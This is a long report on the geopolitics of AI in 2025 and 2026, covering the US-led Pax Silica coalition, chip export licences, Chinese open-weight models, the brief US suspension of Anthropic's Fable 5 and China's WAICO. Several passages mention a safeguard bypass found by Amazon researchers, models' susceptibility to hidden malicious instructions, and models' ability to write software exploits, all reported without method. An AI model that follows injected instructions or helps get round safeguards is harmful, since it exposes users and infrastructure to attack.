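In a trade statement of August 2025, the EU had already offered something in return for access to American chips. It said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of them and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised to try to make such exports easier once the requirements were in place. Seven months earlier, the two commissioners had asked for the EU to be allowed to buy chips without limit, but had offered nothing in return.

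European governments disagree about going further. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) repeats a Euronews report that France had described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in publicising the dispute, but France has indeed stayed out. The European Commission replied that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that American strategy is based on the view that a fragmented Europe is easier to manage. Consistent with this argument, Sweden and Finland signed months before the EU did, so the EU never negotiated the terms for all its members together.

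### Trade deals in place of membership

Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia have stayed outside Pax Silica, but each has signed a trade agreement with the United States that covers critical minerals. Malaysia and Cambodia signed in October 2025 and Indonesia in February 2026. Simanjuntak thinks their approach was sensible, because a bilateral deal brings much of the same investment and market access without publicly aligning them with Washington.

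The agreements are binding, though, and Malaysia's is more demanding than the Pax Silica declaration. Malaysia avoided symbolic alignment with the United States but accepted some of the practical commitments. It promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States. It also agreed to adopt measures equivalent to American import restrictions on other countries, or to settle on a timetable for doing so, when the two governments share a security concern. Malaysian critics said this could drag the country into American disputes with China. The government replied that the provision would apply only where Malaysia shared the concern. It also kept its ban on exporting raw rare-earth ore.

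Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia were among five Southeast Asian countries that signed the founding agreement of WAICO, a China-led AI organisation, according to 蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). Malaysia also began requiring companies in July 2025 to obtain a permit before re-exporting American AI chips, a step Washington had wanted.

Singapore has a similar mixture of ties but joined Pax Silica at the start. In a 2026 survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, 66.3 per cent of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China over the United States if the region had to align with one of them, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier. In the Philippines, 76.8 per cent chose the United States. Simanjuntak attributes the Singaporean result mainly to trade with China and anxiety about American tariffs. She considers signing a way for Singapore to balance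 those commercial ties with its defence relationship with the United States, whose forces use Singaporean bases, while giving up little.

China also invited Singapore to join WAICO. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told parliament in September 2026 that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Analysts quoted by 蕃新聞 saw possible benefits, such as a say in technical standards and less dependence on American suppliers, but warned of American penalties, since Reuters had reported in August that Washington was preparing to make more than a dozen countries choose sides. Teo stressed that Singapore wanted AI systems to work together across borders, because conflicting standards would burden its companies.

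These countries might get better terms by negotiating together. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either bloc in September. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN's new Digital Economy Framework Agreement could help by giving members shared rules to bargain from. Together they could ask for processing plants instead of mines, for technology transfer, or for advance notice before Washington cuts off access to an AI model.

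She doubts that they will. Negotiators finished the agreement only in May 2026, after several members had settled their own minerals deals. Indonesia and the Philippines have most of the region's critical minerals, so they are the countries a joint negotiation would need most and the ones with the strongest reasons to make deals by themselves. Buyers who cannot agree on a common price usually compete with one another, and Washington has been able to settle with each government separately.

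### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica retreat. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The coalition was less than a year old, and this smaller group within it agreed to work more closely on security.

The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) gives the main terms, from a State Department release. The signatories will use a common framework to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems, communications and transport. The programme could therefore cover a port in Singapore or a power station in Qatar, as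 well as a chip factory in South Korea.

The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories have no joint list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week. Some EU members worried that the American definitions were broad enough to limit their own technology policies.

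With a joint control list like CoCom's, states outside the group could not have bought from one member what another refused to sell. The working groups may eventually write such a list, but for now each signatory decides what its own companies may sell to China.

### Licences for a founding member

The day after Singapore signed, BIS published the rule that requires licences to send advanced accelerators to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

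In a careful reply, two Singaporean ministries said jointly that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They were also talking to American officials and the affected companies. The government called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. It did not threaten to leave Pax Silica or to accept WAICO's invitation.

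*Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports how Singapore's neighbours reacted to the rule. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government had prepared for it, did not want the country to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data-centre companies more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

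Malaysia had begun responding before the rule appeared. On 13 November, as the Megaspeed scandal grew, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether that was legal. Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year, in an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks without processors, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there.

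Businesses were waiting for details. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific operations of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim. Companies and governments have until January to submit comments, so a mild public reply may also be a way to keep good relations with officials who can still change it.

Brazil has different interests from the four Asian countries. It has been offering tax breaks to attract data centres, and ByteDance's TikTok has announced a very large one in the north-eastern state of Ceará. That project may help explain why BIS put Brazil on the list, though BIS has not said so. Brazil also has some of the world's largest rare-earth reserves. In September 2026 it passed rules meant to build a rare-earth industry that could challenge China's, according to a headline in 蕃新聞. This gives Brazil something to offer Washington that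 Singapore lacks, but its deposits will not give it much bargaining power until it can refine the ore.

The four Asian governments all responded by promising cooperation or asking for information, which suggests that American leverage over chips was still strong in November 2026. Huawei had just postponed its wider launch abroad, so a data centre in Johor that lost its Nvidia supply had no comparable alternative. But these responses came in the first days, when any government would try to reassure investors. If refusals accumulate, the same governments may look harder for a second supplier.

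### When hedging pays

A government deciding whether to hedge can compare three outcomes. Let C be the value of siding entirely with the club, H the value of dealing with both sides undisturbed, and L the value of what remains if the club punishes it. If p is the probability of punishment, hedging is worthwhile when:

p < (H − C) ÷ (H − L)

Suppose siding with the club is worth 100, successful hedging 110, and hedging followed by punishment 60. The right-hand side is then 10 ÷ 50, so the government should hedge only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 20 per cent. If trade with the rival raises the value of successful hedging to 150, it can accept a risk of up to 56 per cent.

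Hedging helps states more in some markets than in others. Buying Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's brings little benefit, because Huawei has few to sell abroad, and losing access to Nvidia's could ruin a country's data-centre industry. Giving up trade with China would severely damage the economies of Singapore or Malaysia. Most of these states have therefore kept their trade and diplomatic ties with China but given way to the United States on chips. Malaysia withdrew its Ascend announcement within a day, but signed WAICO's founding agreement a year later.

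American officials have also treated the two kinds of dealings differently. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs. The November licences do not appear to be a punishment for ties with WAICO. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil signed WAICO's founding agreement, but Singapore and Thailand did not. Serbia also signed it, according to AsiaOne, and BIS did not add Serbia to the list. The Asian countries on the list all have a data-centre or server trade through which Chinese companies might obtain computing power. The State Department's draft letter would change this by making membership of WAICO itself a reason for exclusion.

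Different parts of the American government recruit coalition members and control chip exports, which helps explain how Singapore could sign a declaration one day and face licence requirements the next. The State Department recruits members for Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department grants chip licences, and the Treasury and National Security Council directed the November rule. An agreement with one of these bodies does not bind the others. This makes the coalition's offer of access less valuable to a prospective member, and a specific licence, like the ones G42 and Humain obtained, more valuable.

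What a state can supply also affects how Washington treats it:

| State | What it can supply | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | the only extreme ultraviolet machines | joined after six months |
| UAE | capital, energy and building sites | large chip approvals, then membership |
| India | chip designers, mineral processing | admitted ten weeks after the launch |
| Kazakhstan | critical minerals | membership despite joining WAICO |
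| Philippines | nickel, land and military bases | membership and an industrial zone |
| Singapore | port, finance and trading services | founding membership, then licences |
| Malaysia | chip packaging, rare-earth refining | trade deal, then licences |
| Indonesia | nickel | trade deal, then licences |
| Thailand | electronics assembly | minerals agreement, then licences |
| Brazil | undeveloped rare-earth deposits | licences |

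Countries that supply something useful seem to win an invitation or a trade deal, but their supplies have not protected those that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. Malaysia packages and tests roughly an eighth of the world's chips and Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and neither is easy to replace. The UAE faced similar suspicions in 2023 and overcame them by removing Chinese equipment and accepting American supervision. This suggests that Washington cares more about checking where its chips go than about gaining another source of minerals.

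The states with the most to supply could respond by restricting exports, as China did with rare earths, but none of the five has threatened to. American companies own many of the packaging plants in Malaysia, and stopping their shipments would put Malaysians out of work before it caused a shortage in California. Chinese companies built and partly own much of Indonesia's nickel industry, so a cut in exports would hurt China first.

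## 2025 and 2026: open Chinese models and restricted American ones

For most states, the alternatives to American AI models have improved much faster than the alternatives to American chips. A company that loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one within days, usually at a lower price, while a data centre that loses its supply of Nvidia chips may wait years for a comparable replacement.

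### Why a model spreads differently from a chip

Once a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can supply every other state without leaving less for its customers at home. DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes and costs almost nothing to copy. Huawei, by contrast, has to make another chip for every new customer, and when it ran short in 2026 it served Chinese buyers first.

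A government that has downloaded a model can also keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, though it has no guarantee of getting the next version.

American chip controls probably gave Chinese developers an extra reason to publish their models. A company short of AI chips cannot serve many foreign customers from its own data centres, but customers who download a model run it on their own chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

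*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counts forks, the copies programmers make of a project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model project linked to China and by 0.012 per project linked to the United States. For each Chinese project, that is about one extra fork every seven weeks. The difference was largest around the chip controls. But new models released in those months may also have contributed to the rise. The Chinese government had promoted open collaboration since 2015, so the controls more likely strengthened an existing policy than created one.

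### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI had introduced the first well-known one, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

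Other Chinese companies followed with larger open models. In November 2025 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek V4 came out in the spring of 2026 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June.

On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. Moonshot itself published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Fable 5 on only 12, according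 to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Some analysts concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Most measurements show a longer gap, though they disagree even about the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, uses a general intelligence index and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the first closed model to reach its level. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

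The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a new customer's work.

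Epoch AI finds that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had estimated four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

### Prices and users

Flanders-China puts K3's average cost at $0.95 per task, which is 65 per cent less than Fable 5 ($2.75) but only 10 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.06). The largest savings come from using a smaller model for routine work. A Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that cheaper models were good enough for many tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

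Adoption abroad is harder to measure, because nobody can track how people use a downloaded model. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for just under 16 per cent. Microsoft estimated at the start of 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. American companies offer little or no service in these countries, so DeepSeek seems to owe much of its share there to exclusion.

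Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese open models at similar rates, and that programmers in both countries adopted them equally fast at first. But American patents almost never mention these models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them but prefer not to say so in a legal document. Companies may also avoid them in products they hope to sell to the government. The study compares only China and the United States, so it cannot show what governments elsewhere chose.

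### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Learning from worked solutions takes far less compute than discovering them. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, but American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. After K3 appeared, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder.

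Moonshot denied the allegation. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) reports the sceptics' main argument, that K3 came out only about two weeks after the Anthropic model it had supposedly copied. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and then for 15 days before K3's launch. That is very little time to make its answers central to training such a large model, though it might have been enough to refine one. The argument also does not rule out distillation from older Claude models, which had been available for months.

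According to The Decoder, K3's weak results in cybersecurity fit the accusation. Fable 5 refuses most requests to attack software, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about how to do it. But a model would also score badly if its developer had not concentrated on hacking. No independent investigator has published an examination of K3's training data.

If Chinese developers do depend on distillation, they can follow the American leaders closely but would struggle to overtake them. The US government would also have a reason to restrict access to the best American models, although this would push more customers towards Chinese ones.

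### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find and repair security flaws.

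Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

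The June directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whereas the directive restricted the use of a model that stayed on its developer's servers. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that American law had not generally treated such remote use as an export.

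The directive hit allies hardest. Chinese users officially had no access to lose, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. Britain and Japan, both founding members of Pax Silica, lost the models on the same terms as everyone else. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks.

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the Amazon technique had revealed only minor flaws. The most worrying result was a demonstration of how to exploit one of these flaws, and later tests found that even Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers, who work for the department that issued the directive, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

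The government relented in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

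Anthropic, an American company, promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious attempts to get around its safeguards, and substantial compute for government research.

### "Trusted partners"

The suspension began three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies. On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders to discuss access, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first for the summit.

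At the G7, French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Europeans had particular reason to want Mythos, because no European bank had it and banks feared that attackers would soon have something similar. After the controls ended, Anthropic and the US government resumed a plan to extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw that access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the meantime, the European Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

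Washington continued to decide access case by case. It had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. By mid-July it was choosing which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In September it was running a "trusted partner" programme that gave companies early access, but nobody outside the administration seemed to know how to qualify, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

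Even Britain could not rely on early access to American models. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. The administration reversed this in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

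The allies appear to have conceded little, if anything, in June. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, although the EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed it while the models were suspended, which might look like a concession in return for access. A week later, a Commission spokesman said that Europe's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The US government also had little time to bargain, because it had imposed the ban over a security scare and lifted it within 18 days. A longer suspension might have brought more concessions, but it might also have brought Moonshot more customers.

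### Who waits when a model is withheld

Open models are the weakest substitute in cybersecurity, so American leverage is greatest there. In July the British and American testing centres tried K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the American models 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The centres had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models.

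A bank that cannot get Mythos has to wait for an open model to catch up, while a foreign intelligence service may steal a model or rent one through a front company. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes this difference with a simple formula for the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after t years:

chance = 1 − e^(−λ × t)

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's baseline uses 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61 per cent of the attackers would have a substitute but only 50 per cent of the defenders, so withholding the AI model would favour the attackers. These rates are assumed, not measured. Publishing an AI model also helps amateur criminals who would never have found a substitute, and Commey finds that this and other drawbacks can make withholding the better policy. Commey's model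 suggests that giving trusted partners access helps only if they get it early enough to repair their systems before attackers catch up.

### What governments are building

Axios reported that the EU stressed digital sovereignty after the June directive. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, called the pursuit of home-grown infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". A government-affairs executive at the Canadian developer Cohere described the mood among governments as "We'll build around what we can't."

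Most of the building had begun earlier. Sovereign AI, the usual name for such programmes, covers everything from training a national model to buying servers for a ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski compare several:

| Programme | Money | Computing power | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | about $148 billion invested since early 2024 | campus of 5 gigawatts planned | American chips, under American conditions |
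| Saudi Arabia | over $100 billion planned | 2.2 gigawatts planned | American technology and rules |
| European Union | €200 billion sought | four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | chips |
| India | none given | supercomputer financed by the UAE | chips and capital |
| Kenya | none given | geothermal-powered campus | hardware and platforms |

The UAE's total includes investments in other countries. South Korea has also made a large commitment. It is funding domestic teams to develop national models, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and leading companies.

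The European programme is the largest joint project, but its planned sites would hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has at one location. Electricity for training would also be more expensive, since European industry pays about twice as much for it as American industry does.

These programmes rarely reduce dependence on American suppliers. In a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that stops using an American cloud company and builds its own data centre usually fills it with American chips, which Washington can also restrict.

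Training a model that was advanced a few years ago is getting cheap. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so over three years the requirement falls by a factor of:

2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 23

A model that cost $50 million in compute to train in 2023 would cost about $2 million in 2026, even without better chips. But the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 43-fold over three years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and large power connections take years.

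A medium-sized state can afford to run open models on its own servers for sensitive government work, which costs tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Much of this work now starts from Chinese models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models such as Meta's Llama for earlier versions. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration the following month. India, another signatory, had announced in early 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

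Such a programme can replace access to the best American models for translation, office work and most programming, although it leaves the country several months behind. That delay may be too long for finding software flaws before an attacker does. National programmes thus weaken the threat of a total cut-off more than they reduce the value of early access to a model like Mythos.

### The limits of an open model

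A free model still needs expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A single copy therefore needs:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 H100s

Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce that to 18. A government could afford either, but each conversation also uses memory, and serving a whole civil service would take many copies. Most buyers would use Nvidia chips. A Malaysian or Brazilian company could download K3 within hours, but under the US rule of November 2026 its supplier would need an American licence to ship the accelerators needed to run it.

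Running a Chinese model on local servers keeps data away from its developer, so several governments that banned DeepSeek's app from official devices did not object to the weights. But local hosting does not make the model safe. CAISI reported in September 2025 that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and users can remove safeguards from any open model. A state that relies on open models also has to defend itself against others who use them for attacks. In October, Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

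The supply of new models also depends on companies that earn little. Anyone with servers can sell access to a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it, and the developer struggles to recover its training costs. Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. Unless investors or the Chinese state keep covering such losses, developers will have to keep their best models closed.

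The Chinese government could also stop the releases. It proposed controls on some AI technology in October 2026, and Compliance Week points out that the government would need to add little to rules it has had since 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski mention one possible trigger, an attack on Chinese interests by someone using a Chinese model.

The US government might also restrict access to Chinese models. In July, after reports that it was considering limits on open ones, a group representing 179 technology founders and companies asked it to preserve access to them. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a separate statement in support of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side. American limits would not directly bind a ministry in Jakarta, but they could affect it if an American cloud company hosts its model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own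 lawful copies of the weights and enough servers to run them. Those copies would protect a state from a sudden cut-off, but they would be out of date within months.

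## July 2025 to December 2026: BRICS and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A government can download a Chinese model or buy a Chinese server without joining any organisation. But China has spent three years building diplomatic institutions around its AI, at first partly through BRICS and then through an organisation of its own.

China's principles for AI governance predate the institutions. On 18 October 2023, a day after the United States widened its chip controls, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and said every state has an equal right to develop the technology.

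### BRICS

BRICS takes its name from its first five members, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Indonesia have joined since the start of 2024. Saudi Arabia has been invited but has never said clearly whether it accepts.

BRICS members agreed in August 2023 to form an AI study group (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin announced a network of AI associations from BRICS and other countries. A month later a China-BRICS AI centre opened in Shanghai to help build infrastructure and train specialists (Basu, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026).

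On 6 July 2025, at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and each state free to write its own rules. They also called for fair access to the technology for developing countries, and for payment to people whose work AI companies use.

This is close to China's position, at least in its wording. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI documents and bodies by how much each emphasises five themes:

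orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each theme counts for 0, 0.5 or 1, so scores can range from −2 to +3. The BRICS statement and China's proposal for WAICO both score +2. The UN's new dialogue and scientific panel score 0, and the European Union's AI Act scores −2. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, assigned the numbers by reading the texts, so the scores cannot show whether Brazil or India would support China on a particular rule.

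BRICS is poorly equipped to turn a statement into a programme. It has no charter or permanent secretariat, its chair changes every year, and it decides by consensus. Its members have also chosen different suppliers. The UAE and India joined the American-led Pax Silica in early 2026. The UAE has large orders of American chips, but the conditions it accepted to get them would make it very hard to share them with Russia or Iran.

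India took over the BRICS chair in January 2026, which made a joint Chinese-led AI project even less likely. In February it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi. At the summit, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said his government wanted "the world" to use American AI "from the bottom up", Basu reports. India then stayed out of WAICO. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* links this decision to the strategic pressures on countries between the two powers. India also has an unresolved border dispute with China, and has long wanted to speak for developing countries itself.

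Setting up its own organisation let China go ahead without India's agreement. Seven of the ten confirmed BRICS members have joined WAICO. India, the UAE and Egypt were not among the 37 states that had signed by the end of July 2026.

### From a speech to a treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, less than three weeks after the Rio summit. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and cited the shortage of AI chips as an obstacle. He also presented a 13-point plan for international cooperation on AI. The government was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025).

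Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could take part, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That November, Xi promoted the plan to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea. Only five of APEC's other 20 members had signed by the end of July 2026: Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei.

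In May 2026 Basu observed that developing countries were using Chinese AI products and attending Chinese seminars, but had not backed the proposed organisation. Many of them did so on 16 July, when representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present.

Several governments sent ministers responsible for the economy or digital policy. Kazakhstan's minister of artificial intelligence and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs signed for their countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services.

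Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through diplomats already posted to China, which requires very little of a government.

Ratification requires more of a government and has been slower. China ratified the agreement on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). American export controls bar both countries from the best chips, so they have more reason than most members to want an alternative.

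### What the founding agreement contains

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members undertake to promote cooperation on AI, and to keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair", under the principles of the UN Charter. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from the European standards bodies' office in China, summarises the structure:

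- A Council makes the decisions and can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies.
- A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.
- Any state can become a member, and the Council can admit non-member states and international organisations as observers.

The organisation's first priority is capacity-building, which includes training, joint research and policy exchanges. Its second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers and partners, and its third is to support the UN's work on AI and development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications agencies in the former Soviet region, also lists technical tasks, such as harmonising standards and making different AI systems work together.

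WAICO is open to every state and has no test of political values. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 mostly by advanced economies, asks its members to share democratic values and respect human rights. Guey and colleagues found no other operating organisation that combined WAICO's admission rule with a general AI agenda centred on development. The International Telecommunication Union has nearly universal membership and works on the digital divide, but its mandate is telecommunications.

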